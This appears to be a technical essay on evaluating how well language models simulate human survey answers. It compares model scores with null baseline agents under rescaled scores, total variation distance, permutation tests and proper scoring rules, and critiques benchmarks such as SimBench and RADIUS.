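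Weather forecasters call such numbers skill scores. They often grade rain forecasts by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for no rain). If it rains on 20 percent of days, a forecaster who says "20 percent" every day gets a Brier score of 0.16 without using any information about that day's weather. A forecaster with a Brier score of 0.12 therefore has a skill score of 1 − 0.12/0.16 = 0.25. For yes-or-no forecasts, meteorologists use kappa, which they call the Heidke skill score.

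The usual null agent in forecasting is climatology, the long-run frequency of the event, which corresponds to the average-human null rather than the uniform null. A forecaster who says "50 percent" every day has a Brier score of 0.25. If that score were the zero point and the event occurred on 20 percent of days, a forecaster who always said "20 percent" would have a skill of 0.36 instead of 0.

A null agent may score above 0 on a measure that runs from 0 to 1. *Twin-2K-500* uses a measure that gives partial credit for near misses. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) calls this measure ordinal alignment and describes it as the field's settled way to score predictions about individuals. The score is 0 only when the prediction is at one end of the scale and the person's answer is at the other. On a scale from 1 to 7, if the person answered 5, a prediction of 6 scores 0.83, but so does an agent that always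 answers 4. The prediction's score becomes 0 if scores are rescaled to put that agent at zero, and 0.46 if they are rescaled to put the random agent there.

Researchers sometimes set the zero point by judgment. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) scores several kinds of result from 0 to 100, using a chosen tolerance for each. Its example for correlations uses a tolerance of 0.5. If two questionnaires correlate at 0.45 among people and at 0.30 in the simulation, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.5, or 70 out of 100. An agent whose answers to the two questionnaires are unrelated has a correlation of 0 and scores 10. If the human correlation were 0.20, the same agent would score 60.

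### The SimBench score

*SimBench*, which Hu and colleagues released in October 2025 and published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, has a null agent in its main formula. For one question, the basic version is

S = 100 × (1 − TVD(people, model) / TVD(people, uniform))

The benchmark's 20 datasets include surveys, moral dilemmas, choices between gambles, ratings of jokes and personality tests, with participants from more than 130 countries. In the main part, models predict the answers of each dataset's participants as a whole. Hu and colleagues took at most 500 questions from each dataset for this part. In the second part, models predict the answers of specific groups, such as people aged 30 to 49, in another 6,343 cases from five large surveys. The overall score is the average over both parts.

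They tested 45 models, using the probabilities of the answer letters for base models and asking models trained further as assistants to state percentages. The table shows some of the results, with the average TVD beside each score.

| Model | SimBench score | Average TVD |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40.80 | 0.191 |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.55 | 0.209 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 34.52 | 0.211 |
| Gemma 3 27B (assistant) | 18.33 | 0.272 |
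| Llama 3.1 70B (assistant) | 16.56 | 0.263 |
| OLMo 2 32B (best base model) | 15.90 | 0.283 |
| Uniform null | 0 | 0.348 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (assistant) | −0.15 | 0.317 |
| Gemma 3 4B (assistant) | −1.91 | 0.339 |
| OLMo 2 7B (assistant) | −21.36 | 0.404 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at 40.80, while 34 of the 45 models scored below 20, including ten below zero. Larger models generally did better. More reasoning before answering made little difference. It raised o4-mini's score from 27.77 to 28.99 and lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 40.80 to 39.46.

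Scores also varied widely between datasets. The best models reached about 60 on OpinionQA, but they often did worse than the uniform null on a test of Machiavellianism, questions about conspiracy theories and the jokes. Raw distances alone could hide this, as with the book ratings in the benchmark by Meister and colleagues. Hu and colleagues suggest that assistant training may make models less likely to predict answers that conflict with how they are trained to behave.

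A score of 40.80 means that the model's error was about 41 percent smaller than the uniform null's. The formula compares the model's distance from people with the null's distance from people and leaves out the distance between the model and the null. The score therefore doesn't support Hu and colleagues' further conclusion that the model's predictions were still closer to the uniform distribution than to people's answers. On question A of the running example, the example model scores only 25, yet it is 0.15 from people and 0.30 from the uniform distribution.

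### One denominator per question or per dataset

The basic formula breaks down on questions where people are evenly or nearly evenly split. If 51 percent say yes and 49 percent say no, the uniform null's distance is 0.01. A model that predicts 55 percent yes has a distance of only 0.04, but that is four times the null's, so it scores −300. It would need perfect scores on three other questions to bring its average to zero. If people split exactly evenly, the denominator is 0 and the score is undefined.

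Small denominators are also unreliable. Choices13k, the dataset of gambles, averages 17 responses per question. If the wider population were evenly split between two gambles, a sample of 17 people would still differ from an even split by about 10 percentage points on average, and the denominator would be entirely sampling noise.

Hu and colleagues therefore divide by the uniform null's average distance over the whole dataset:

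Sᵢ = 100 × (1 − TVD(peopleᵢ, modelᵢ) / average TVD(people, uniform) in the dataset)

In the running example, the uniform null's distance is 0.20 on question A and 0.60 on question B, so the shared denominator is 0.40. The table compares the two versions.

| Agent | Question A, own denominator | Question B, own denominator | Average, own denominators | Average, shared denominator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
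| Example model | 25 | 75 | 50 | 62.5 |
| Average-human null | −12.5 | 62.5 | 25 | 43.75 |
| Majority null | −200 | 75 | −62.5 | 6.25 |
| Uniform null | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The example model is equally far from people on both questions, but with separate denominators an error on A lowers the score three times as much as the same error on B. This affects the majority null most, because it does very badly on A, where the uniform null is hard to beat, and its good result on B doesn't offset that.

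The shared denominator gives equal errors equal weight within a dataset, but it also means that a positive score on one *SimBench* question doesn't show that the model beat the uniform null on that question. With a denominator of 0.40, the uniform null itself gets 50 on question A and −50 on question B, and only its average is 0. To check whether the model beat the null on a single question, a reader has to compare the raw distances.

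### When rescaling changes the order of models

On a single dataset with one shared denominator, rescaling does not change how models rank. Every model's distance is divided by the same number and subtracted from 1, so the model with the smallest distance still comes first. Correlations with other measures keep their strength, but their sign flips because a low distance becomes a high score. In this case, rescaling only makes the number easier to interpret, for instance by showing whether a model is better than the null agent.

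Averaging scores with different denominators can change the order. In the example, the majority null is slightly ahead of the uniform null with a shared denominator and far behind it with separate ones. *SimBench* uses a different denominator for each dataset, and its results include real cases of such reversals. For example, Llama 3.1 70B has a lower average TVD than Gemma 3 27B (0.263 vs. 0.272), but also a lower score (16.56 vs. 18.33).

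The same effect can change the sign of a model's score. Hu and colleagues describe the ten models with negative scores as farther from people, on average, than the uniform distribution. By average TVD, this is true of only seven. The other three, Llama 3.1 8B and the two versions of Gemma 3 4B, were closer to people than the uniform null was. They must have done relatively badly on datasets where the uniform null was already close to people, because dividing by the null's small distance magnifies errors on those datasets.

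Neither ranking is wrong. Averaging raw distances treats an error of 0.05 as equally serious on every dataset, while rescaling by dataset treats it as more serious where a null agent would also have come close. Rescaling is reasonable for measuring what models have learned about people, but a researcher who wants to use a model's predictions probably cares more about the raw error.

A third option uses a single denominator for the whole benchmark, which preserves the order of the raw distances. On the published averages, this would raise Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 40.80 to about 45. Readers can calculate any of these versions if a benchmark publishes the model's and the null agent's distances for each dataset.

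Like subtracting a null agent's score, rescaling can also create a gap between a single model's scores for different groups. If the two questions in the example were two groups of people, the model's raw distances would be equal for both groups, but its rescaled scores would differ by 50 points.

### Instruction tuning

Hu and colleagues used the score to study instruction tuning, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. They compared 13 base models with their tuned versions and grouped the questions by the normalized entropy of people's answers. Where people largely agreed, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. The gain shrank as disagreement grew, disappeared at a normalized entropy of about 0.8, and became a loss beyond that. The correlation between entropy and gain was −0.94. If this pattern holds, tuning should raise the score on question B (entropy 0.39)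 and lower it on question A (0.92).

The correlation looks so strong partly because each point is an average over many questions. When Hu and colleagues fitted a regression to individual questions, it explained only 17 percent of the variation in TVD, even with dataset and model included alongside entropy.

The zero point doesn't affect this result. On any one question, the difference between two models' scores is

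S(tuned) − S(base) = 100 × (TVD(base) − TVD(tuned)) / denominator

and the null agent appears only in the denominator, which sets the size of the units.

But two agents that can't read would show the same pattern. With the shared denominator of 0.40, replacing the uniform null with the majority null changes the score by −100 on question A and by +112.5 on question B. The reversal at high entropy could therefore arise just because tuned models concentrate their predictions on fewer options. It doesn't by itself show that tuned models understand consensus questions better, or that base models know more about disagreement. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that base models' answers were close to uniform after correcting for the order of the options, which alone would make base models score well on contested questions.

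Hu and colleagues tried to separate these effects with a mediation analysis, which splits the effect of tuning into a part that acts through the entropy of the model's predictions and a remainder. Tuning made predictions more concentrated, which lowered scores by 1.74 points on average. The remainder raised scores by 6.46 points, for a net gain of 4.72. They attribute the remainder mostly to better instruction-following.

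The remainder probably also includes the effect of changing how the models answered, because base models supplied token probabilities and tuned models stated percentages. When Hu and colleagues used token probabilities for tuned models, the scores were much lower, many of them far below zero. The 4.72 points therefore measure the combined benefit of tuning a model and asking it for percentages, and tuning alone might have had a different effect.

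Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained on records of psychology experiments, scored 8.54, compared with 1.21 for the base model. Both used the same method of answering, based on token probabilities. Centaur's scores rose with the entropy of people's answers, while the ordinary assistant version's fell. With a dataset-level denominator, the uniform null's scores also rise with entropy, so the upward slope alone is not a sign that Centaur represents disagreement well. Its higher average is better evidence that the extra training helped.

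### Scores for specific groups

Models scored lower when predicting a specific group's answers than when predicting the whole population's answers to the same questions. Hu and colleagues tested five of the best models, and the average drop ranged from 1.27 points for DeepSeek-V3 to 4.61 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. The drop was largest when people were grouped by how religious they are (9.91), followed by political views (4.97), and was much smaller for age (1.50) and gender (1.24). Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups differed most, so they regard these figures as an upper bound.

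An agent that ignored the group description would tend to show drops like these. Suppose a population has two groups of equal size, and 80 percent of one group say yes but only 20 percent of the other do. The population as a whole is evenly split, so an agent that always predicts an even split is exactly right about the population but off by 0.30 for each group.

This happens because overestimates for one group and underestimates for another cancel out in the pooled answers. For any fixed prediction, the average distance from the groups, weighted by their size, is at least as large as the distance from the population they make up. This gap is usually larger when the groups disagree more, which may be why religion and politics came out worst. The drops show that models adjust too little or incorrectly for the differences between groups, but not that describing a group made the predictions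 worse.

### Which null agent defines zero

Hu and colleagues chose the uniform null because it represents a guess with no knowledge and works for any number of options. They argue that a majority null would contain some information about people's answers, so zero would be harder to interpret as "no skill". This is a good reason to report the uniform null, but a model can beat it with very general knowledge, such as knowing that people rarely choose "refused" or that most respondents to certain surveys pick a moderate answer.

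On the two-question example, the average-human null has a TVD of 0.225 on both questions, so it scores 43.75 when the uniform null defines zero. This agent can't tell the two questions apart, yet it scores higher than the best result on *SimBench*. If the average-human null defined zero instead, the example model's score would fall from 62.5 to 33.3.

The score of 43.75 comes from a toy example and shouldn't be compared with *SimBench* scores. It is also inflated, because the average includes the question being answered. If the agent had to answer each question with the other question's distribution, its TVD would be 0.45 and its score −12.5.

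Real surveys give a similar result to the more generous version. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, tested 16 models on 961 survey questions, most of them from *SimBench*. They count a prediction as worth r respondents if its average squared error equals that of a survey of r randomly chosen people. Predicting equal shares for all options was worth 4.4 respondents. A version of the average-human null that averages human answers to other questions with the same options was worth 8.1, more than any of the five open models, which were worth between 6.2 and 7.5.

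These figures convert easily into rescaled scores. The average squared error of a prediction worth r respondents is V/r, where V depends only on the human answers and is the same for every model. The rescaled score is therefore

1 − (null agent's worth) / (model's worth)

The table applies this formula with each of the two null agents at zero.

| Predictor | Worth in respondents | Score with uniform null at zero | Score with average-human null at zero |
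|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 23.2 | 81 | 65 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.7 | 79 | 61 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 9.6 | 54 | 16 |
| Average-human null | 8.1 | 46 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 7.5 | 41 | −8 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 6.2 | 29 | −31 |
| Uniform null | 4.4 | 0 | −84 |

Qwen3.8 27B appears fairly skilled when the uniform null is set to zero, but the second column shows that reusing the average answer to similar questions, without a model, would have done slightly better. GPT-6 Luna also looks much less impressive in that column, while the two strongest models clearly capture more than the usual pattern of survey answers. The models rank in the same order in both columns because each column uses one denominator for all the questions.

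The average-human null can't replace the uniform null everywhere because, like the dataset-wide majority null, it needs answer options that mean the same thing from question to question. A personality test has such options, but a general-knowledge quiz doesn't. A benchmark such as *SimBench* could report the average-human null for the datasets where it makes sense and keep the uniform null for the overall score. Whenever a paper gives a rescaled score, it should state which null agent defines zero, because the same predictions can score 41 out of 100 with one null and −8 with another.

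### Newer models

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the *SimBench* paper, came out in February 2025. Much stronger models have appeared since, and they probably score higher. In *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) tested 85 models trained with different amounts of computing power. Errors in predicting World Values Survey answers and choices in psychology experiments fell steadily as computing power increased. Tests on 35 larger models suggested that performance on most such tasks would keep improving with scale, although some human tendencies, such as risk aversion, were exceptions.

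The results of Bang and colleagues fit this expectation, but the 81 for Claude Fable 5.2 can't be compared with the 40.80 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The 81 comes mostly from opinion survey questions, on which models tend to do well, and it uses squared error instead of TVD. Squaring gives more weight to the uniform null's large errors on lopsided questions, which usually raises the rescaled score. In the two-question example, the same predictions score 62.5 by TVD and 88 by squared error.

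Newer models may also have seen some older survey results in training. Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 345 respondents on 21 questions from the General Social Survey, far more than on any other survey. Bang and colleagues therefore added 250 questions from polls conducted in October and November 2026, after all the models had been trained. On these questions, Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 49.1 respondents and the uniform null was worth 5.4, which gives the model a rescaled score of 89. The 16 models ranked almost the same as on the older questions, so memorization can't explain the strongest models' lead. However, the new polls came mainly from the United States and Western Europe, where every model did better.

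For groups within a population, Bang and colleagues report a more demanding null agent that gives the whole population's real answer for every group. Across 20 groups in weekly American polls, this agent was as informative as 15 respondents from the group. The GPT and Claude models, which saw no real answers, were as informative as between 6 and 27 respondents. When this agent's score is set to zero, the models' scores range from −150 for GPT-6 Luna to 44 for Claude Fable 5.2.

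For men and women, whose views are usually close to the population average, the population's answer was worth 179 respondents and the best model 34, so the model's rescaled score is about −430. The model predicted men and women more accurately than it predicted the 20 groups on average, but the null agent's error was so small that dividing the model's moderate error by it gave a large negative score. A rescaled score this far below zero reflects the strength of the null agent more than the quality of the model, and the raw errors are easier to interpret.

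## Checking a metric with null agents before adopting it

Researchers can check a metric before relying on it by scoring agents whose quality they already know. They score null agents, the systems they want to compare and, if possible, a second sample of people on the same questions. If the second sample doesn't score clearly higher than the null agents, the metric is not worth adopting. If people do well but the systems score no better than null agents, either the systems are poor or the metric misses something the systems do well. A second metric can help to find out which.

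### Three null agents and three sets of personas

Łajewska, Davidson and colleagues (2026), in *RADIUS*, ran most of this check on simulated surveys, but without a second sample of people. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as 1,000 personas from each of three sources: answers to social science surveys, film critics' reviews on Rotten Tomatoes, and records of online purchases. They then compared the pooled answers with people's answers to more than 300 questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), a survey of American adults, and from parts of OpinionQA on family life, politics, and food and medicine.

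Their suite has four measures:

- Top rank match is 1 if the simulation's most popular option is also people's favourite, and 0 otherwise. If the human data can't separate the favourite from other options, any of the tied options counts.
- Rank correlation compares the order of all the options, from most to least popular.
- TVD compares the percentages.
- Distribution homogeneity is 1 if a chi-square test finds no significant difference between the two sets of answers, and 0 otherwise.

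They also computed several older metrics, including the SimBench score, which puts the uniform null at zero. They used three null agents: the uniform null, a normal-shaped one that spreads its answers over the options in a bell curve, and a random one that draws a new arbitrary distribution for each question. The table gives the results on the GSS.

| Agent | Top option right (%) | Rank correlation (0 to 1) | TVD | SimBench score |
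|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personas from social surveys | 70 | 0.82 | 0.31 | −64.7 |
| Personas from film reviews | 67 | 0.76 | 0.38 | −119.2 |
| Personas from purchases | 77 | 0.83 | 0.34 | −98.5 |
| Normal-shaped null | 45 | 0.61 | 0.25 | −0.1 |
| Random null | 38 | 0.48 | 0.39 | −105.8 |
| Uniform null | 10 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.0 |

The normal-shaped null was closer to people by TVD than any of the simulations were, although its lead over the personas from social surveys was not statistically significant. All three simulations were well ahead of it on both ranking measures. The SimBench score was negative for 8 of the 9 combinations of persona source and survey in the main results. The exception was the social survey personas on politics, which scored 10.4.

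The size of the negative scores is misleading. Scores calculated from the ratio of average TVDs on the GSS are about −22, −50 and −34 for the three simulations, far less extreme than those reported. Łajewska and colleagues therefore seem to have used a separate denominator for each question, which magnifies errors on questions where people are almost evenly split. With one denominator per survey, as in *SimBench*, 8 of the 9 scores would still be negative.

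Distribution homogeneity didn't separate the simulations from the null agents, because nearly every agent failed it on nearly every question in every survey. With 1,000 simulated answers and often thousands of human ones, the chi-square test detects differences too small to matter. For example, it rejected a simulation with a TVD of only 0.08.

### Blind metrics or badly shaped simulations

Łajewska and colleagues conclude that their suite distinguishes meaningful simulation from noise more reliably than distance metrics do. On this view, a simulation can score well on TVD by producing a plausibly shaped distribution of answers, and identifying which answer people prefer improves its score too little.

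The other reading is that TVD is right and the simulated distributions have the wrong shape. Łajewska and colleagues partly accept this too, noting that the simulated answers concentrate on one or two options. On a GSS question about sexual relations between two adults of the same sex, 55 percent of people and 99.8 percent of the simulated respondents chose the same answer. The simulation gets the most common answer right, but its TVD is 0.45, compared with 0.40 for the uniform null. Assuming equal shares would give a slightly better estimate of how many people hold the minority views.

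The published counts for this question allow a simple test of both readings. An equal mixture of the simulation's distribution and the uniform null would have a TVD of 0.22, about half that of either one alone. Identifying the favourite answer therefore does improve the simulation's TVD once its overconfidence is reduced. One question is weak evidence, but researchers could repeat the test on a whole survey, provided they use other questions to choose the mixing weight.

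The family questions give another reason not to assume that TVD is at fault. On those questions, the normal-shaped null also beat the simulations on rank correlation, with 0.71 against 0.49 to 0.62. Łajewska and colleagues interpret this as the language model failing to beat a trivial baseline. If a null agent's win on rank correlation counts against the simulation, its win on TVD may too.

Ranking metrics can also fail to show whether an agent's answers depend on the content of the questions. In the two-question example, the average-human null ranks all the options correctly on both questions, so it gets perfect scores for the top option and for rank correlation. The example model gets the same scores, and only the distances differ (0.15 against 0.225 by TVD). Łajewska and colleagues didn't test an average-human null, which might have done better on the rankings than their three agents.

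### A better distance with the wrong favourite

The strongest evidence in *RADIUS* for adding a ranking measure comes from a small DeepSeek model that Łajewska and colleagues fine-tuned on World Values Survey answers, using a method Cao and colleagues published in 2025. On 7,329 test questions, the average TVD fell from 0.50 to 0.26, and the share of questions where the model's top answer matched the most popular survey answer rose from 37 to 54 percent.

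Fine-tuning improved TVD on 82.5 percent of the questions, but on 45.9 percent of those improved questions the tuned model still predicted the wrong favourite. Across all questions, 21.4 percent had the wrong favourite despite a TVD below 0.3, which would usually look like a good match. Such a simulator could easily mislead, for instance, a company choosing which product to launch.

Łajewska and colleagues also report that 67.7 percent of the questions with a better TVD showed no improvement in top rank match. This overstates the problem, because on roughly a quarter of these questions with a better TVD the model already had the right favourite before fine-tuning and kept it. Top rank match also treats all wrong favourites alike. In one of the paper's OpinionQA examples, people split 53 to 46 percent between two statements and the simulation split 45 to 54. This is a complete failure on top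 rank match, though the TVD is 0.08.

### Chance levels of ranking metrics

Spearman's rank correlation, r, runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for the same order, and a random order gets 0 on average. Łajewska and colleagues convert it to a scale from 0 to 1:

RC = (r + 1) / 2

The paper describes an RC of 0 as no correlation, but it means a perfectly reversed order. No correlation gives an RC of 0.5, and the random null accordingly scores 0.46 to 0.50 on the four surveys. The film-review personas' 0.49 on the family questions and the DeepSeek model's 0.48 before fine-tuning are therefore no better than chance. Reporting r itself would avoid the confusion.

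A random guess at the top option is right with probability g/K, where K is the number of options and g is the number that count as tied for first place. The size of the human sample affects g. If the percentages for question A came from 1,000 people, the first option would be the clear favourite, and a random guess would be right 25 percent of the time. With 100 people, the confidence intervals of the first two options would overlap, raising the chance level to 50 percent. With 20 people, all four options would count as tied, and every agent would get full marks.

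As with accuracy, the uniform null's score on these metrics depends on how the software handles ties, which is probably why the null identified the top option on only 10 percent of GSS questions but 30 percent of the political ones. A random agent gives the chance level more reliably. Where the order of the options is fixed, researchers should also add an agent that always ranks them in the order listed, since that agent gets everything right on questions A and B.

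### Means, patterns and distributions

Moon and colleagues score three aspects of the noodle experiment separately: the error in the average answer under each offer, the correlation between human and model averages across the 12 offers, and the distance between the full distributions. Their reference agents come from the human data alone. Besides the uniform null and the average-human null, they use an agent that always gives the exact human mean for each offer, with no variation between people. This last agent is built from the target data, so it isn't an uninformed baseline, but its score shows whether a metric ignores variation between people.

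The table gives the results for the number of packs bought. Lower is better except for the correlation.

| Agent | Error in mean | Correlation across offers | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.43 | 0.77 | 1.47 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.73 | 0.54 | 1.81 |
| Average-human null | 0.58 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Human mean for each offer | 0 | 1 | 2.67 |
| Uniform null | 4.48 | 0 | 4.62 |

Of the ten models, Qwen3-VL-8B had the smallest error in the mean, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation and the smallest distance. No model came near the average-human null on distance, and two were farther from people than the agent that always gives the mean. A researcher who looked only at the correlation would conclude, apparently correctly, that Gemini had learned something about the offers. The researcher would also need the distance to see that Gemini's answers vary far too little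 or in the wrong way.

On brand choice, Qwen2.5-VL-72B had a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.014, compared with 0.074 for the average-human null, and four other models also beat that null. No model beat the null on whether people would buy noodles at all. About 95 percent of people said yes whatever the offer, so the null's divergence was only 0.001. A metric that separates models from a null agent on one question can therefore leave almost no room to do so on another.

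Moon and colleagues point out that the offers changed people's answers only modestly, which makes the average-human null unusually strong. The null also benefits because the same 52 people, all in their twenties, answered under all 12 offers. Their individual habits, such as always buying ten packs, would therefore appear in both the null and the targets. A different group of 52 people would not have matched the targets so closely, so a model shouldn't have to match them that closely either.

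Correlation is undefined for an agent that gives the same answer under every offer, because its answers don't vary. Moon and colleagues list it as 0 for their null agents but leave it blank for the four models that predicted a purchase every time, although both groups behave the same way.

### Shuffling the human answers

A researcher can also build the null agents into the metric, by testing whether predictions fit their own questions better than they fit other questions. The procedure has four steps:

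1. Score each prediction against people's answers to the same question. The example model's average TVD is 0.15.
2. Shuffle the human answers between questions and score the predictions again. When the prediction for question A meets people's answers to B, and the reverse, the average TVD is 0.30.
3. Repeat the shuffle many times and average the results. Two questions allow only one swap, but a real survey allows a huge number.
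4. Subtract the matched distance from the shuffled one. The example model has a gap of 0.15.

An agent that gives the same distribution for every question has a gap of exactly 0, because the swap only changes the order of the human answers it is compared with. The uniform null averages 0.40 before and after the swap, and the agent that always picks the first option averages 0.375 both times. This result holds for any metric that averages over questions, so the researcher doesn't have to calculate a chance level for each metric.

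The shuffles also provide a significance test. If b out of R shuffles give a score at least as good as the matched score, then

p = (b + 1) / (R + 1)

Shuffling only makes sense among questions with the same answer options. Otherwise an agent could get a positive gap by recognizing the format, such as knowing that yes-or-no questions have two answers. The gap also doesn't penalize exaggeration. An agent that predicted 0, 50, 30 and 20 percent for question A would have a gap of 0.45 on that question, the same as an agent that predicted people's answers perfectly. Researchers should therefore report the gap alongside the ordinary distance and not optimize the gap alone.

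The idea has a theoretical basis in peer prediction, which studies how to pay people for honest judgments when nobody can check the answers. If the payment depends only on agreeing with another rater, both can collect it by calling everything "good". *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) analyses a remedy by Dasgupta and Ghosh. A rater gains a point for agreeing with a peer on a task they share, and loses a point if their report on a second task matches the peer's report on a third.

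In an example from Shnayder and colleagues, two raters both see signal 1 on 40 percent of tasks, both see signal 2 on 30 percent, and differ on the rest. Each sees signal 1 on 55 percent of tasks. If both report honestly, they agree on 70 percent of shared tasks and on 0.55² + 0.45², or 50.5 percent, of unrelated ones. The expected payment is the difference, 0.195. A rater who always reports signal 1 agrees with an honest peer 55 percent of the time on both shared and unrelated tasks, and so earns nothing on average. The expected payment equals the numerator of Cohen's kappa.

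*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) calls a strategy uninformative if its reports don't depend on what the rater saw. This is equivalent to the definition of a null agent. Shnayder and colleagues found that counting only exact matches can fail when there are more than two possible reports. On a grading scale, a rater who sees a 4 may expect the peer to have seen a 4 or a 5. Their mechanism therefore gives credit for any pair of reports that occur together more often than chance would predict. Survey answers on a scale have the same structure, so a shuffled test of agreement should also give credit for near misses.

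### A permutation test on 37 models

In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) applied a shuffle to a more complicated metric. They gave 37 models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and had them fill in questionnaires about work. People tend to answer items about the same trait in similar ways. Factor analysis summarizes this pattern with loadings, which measure how strongly each item is tied to each underlying trait. Tucker's φ measures how similar the models' loadings are to people's, with 1 for a perfect match.

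Before calculating φ, the software pairs the model's factors with the human ones in the way that fits best, so even unrelated loadings can produce a high φ. To find out how high φ gets by chance, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė shuffled the item labels of each model's loadings 500 times and recalculated φ after each shuffle.

| Questionnaire | Mean φ | Mean φ after shuffling | Models that beat chance |
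|---|---|---|---|
| Work performance | 0.828 | 0.365 | 30 of 30 |
| Work engagement | 0.859 | 0.764 | 27 of 37 |
| Attitudes to change | 0.770 | 0.730 | 16 of 37 |
| Engagement with change | 0.802 | 0.708 | 20 of 37 |

The raw values are higher for work engagement than for work performance, but the evidence that models reproduced the human structure is much stronger for work performance. One model's φ of 0.856 on work engagement was still within the range of chance. Seven models are missing from the work performance results because their factor analysis didn't produce a usable solution.

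Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė attribute the high chance level on work engagement to its 17 items and three factors. That can't be the whole explanation, because the work performance questionnaire has 18 items and three subscales but a much lower chance level. A likelier cause is that people's answers to the other three questionnaires mostly reflect a single general attitude. When every item is tied to the same trait, swapping the labels changes little. A model can therefore fail the test on such a questionnaire without having the structure wrong, because the items have little structure beyond the shared trait.

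The same check works for written replies. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, test metrics that compare a text with a reference text. In one test they replace the text with one written for a different task, which a sound metric should score lower. Some of the metrics also subtract the text's similarity to an unrelated reference, which removes credit for generic phrasing. In their experiments, an LLM judge correlated best with human ratings but was easier to manipulate than these metrics, so agreement with people on ordinary texts is not a sufficient test.

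### Proper scoring rules

Shuffling removes credit for answers that ignore the question. Some metrics also reward an agent for stating something other than its best estimate, and a proper scoring rule removes that incentive. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a rule proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution, and strictly proper if every other forecast does worse.

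The two best-known examples score a predicted distribution q against the option i that one person chose:

log loss = −log qᵢ

Brier loss = Σₖ (qₖ − oₖ)², where oₖ is 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others

Lower is better for both. The table shows the expected results on question A (40, 30, 20 and 10 percent) beside expected accuracy, for which higher is better.

| Agent | Expected accuracy | Log loss (bits) | Brier loss |
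|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 0.30 | 1.85 | 0.70 |
| Example model | 0.33 | 1.92 | 0.73 |
| Uniform null | 0.25 | 2.00 | 0.75 |
| Average-human null | 0.34 | 2.00 | 0.77 |
| Majority null | 0.40 | infinite | 1.20 |

The true distribution comes first on both proper rules and fourth out of five on accuracy. To see why, suppose an agent moves a small amount of probability, ε, from the second option to the first. Its expected accuracy changes by

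ε(p₁ − p₂) = 0.1ε

This is positive whatever the agent has already predicted, so it always pays to move more, until everything is on the first option. Under the log rule (with natural logarithms), the expected gain is

ε(p₁/q₁ − p₂/q₂)

and under the Brier rule it is

2ε[(p₁ − q₁) − (p₂ − q₂)]

Both gains are zero when the prediction equals the true distribution, and they turn negative if the agent then keeps moving probability to the first option. *Scoring Rules*, an online text on forecasting, describes the Brier rule as the simple rule behind accuracy, plus a quadratic penalty for pushing predictions towards 0 or 1.

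TVD can stop being a good metric when researchers compute it one person at a time. The TVD between a prediction q and a single answer i is 1 − qᵢ, so its average over people is one minus the expected accuracy, and the majority null again gets the best score. Researchers should therefore pool people's answers before computing TVD.

Proper rules also make the uniform null's score easy to find, because its Brier loss is always 1 − 1/K and its log loss is always log K, however people answer. The best possible loss still depends on the question. For the Brier rule it is 1 − Σₖ pₖ², which is 0.70 on question A and 0.27 on question B. *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?* (2026) therefore interprets Brier scores only within each task. On question A, a perfect prediction beats the uniform null by just 0.05, so it takes many such questions to show that a model predicts better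 than the null.

A proper scoring rule doesn't guarantee that null agents do badly. On question B, the majority null and the example model both have a Brier loss of 0.30. Gneiting and Raftery also warn that rescaling a proper score into a skill score generally makes it improper, although for the Brier score the advantage of misreporting disappears as the number of forecasts grows.

### Individual answers under a proper rule

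A follow-up by Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, *Probable but Not Valid*, used a proper scoring rule to test 14 models that return a probability for each point on a scale. The main measure was the ranked probability score, which squares the differences between the predicted and actual running totals and so accounts for the order of the options. The reference agent predicted the same thing for everyone, the answer frequencies of 163 other employees on each question, and used no information about the individual.

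All 14 models did worse than this reference agent, by 6 to 55 percent. The uniform null did 42 percent worse, and most models beat it, but at least one did not. Rounding each model's average to a single answer raised the range to 48 to 105 percent, which is worse than the uniform null in every case.

Models look better when they are scored by a distance between pooled distributions. When the study averaged each model's probabilities over the 100 respondents, the Jensen–Shannon divergence from people's answers was between 0.04 and 0.16. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports an even sharper contrast on the GSS. The models' stated distributions diverged from people's by only 0.011 to 0.023, but on log loss and Brier loss for individual answers the models at best tied with a simple baseline. These results are compatible because an agent that copies the population's percentages has a divergence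 of 0, while the loss on individual answers tests whether a model has any information beyond those percentages.

### Null agents in composite scores and leaderboards

Composite scores can hide a high chance level in one of their components. *Plausible but Not Valid* combines five components into one score. One of its reference agents draws each answer from the human frequencies for that question, without regard to the respondent. This agent scored 0.997 for the distributions of single answers, higher than any language model, but 0.011 for the correlations between items. The distribution component alone would therefore have ranked this agent first, even though its respondents are incoherent.

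The same agent scored 0.67 on a component that tests whether attitudes to change affect performance through engagement at work. To compute the score, the error in the size of this effect is divided by 0.5 and subtracted from 1. The effect among people was only 0.16, so an agent whose answers show no effect loses about a third of a point. Five language models scored 0 because they exaggerated the effect. Unrelated answers are enough to score 0.67, so that score is not a sign of moderate success.

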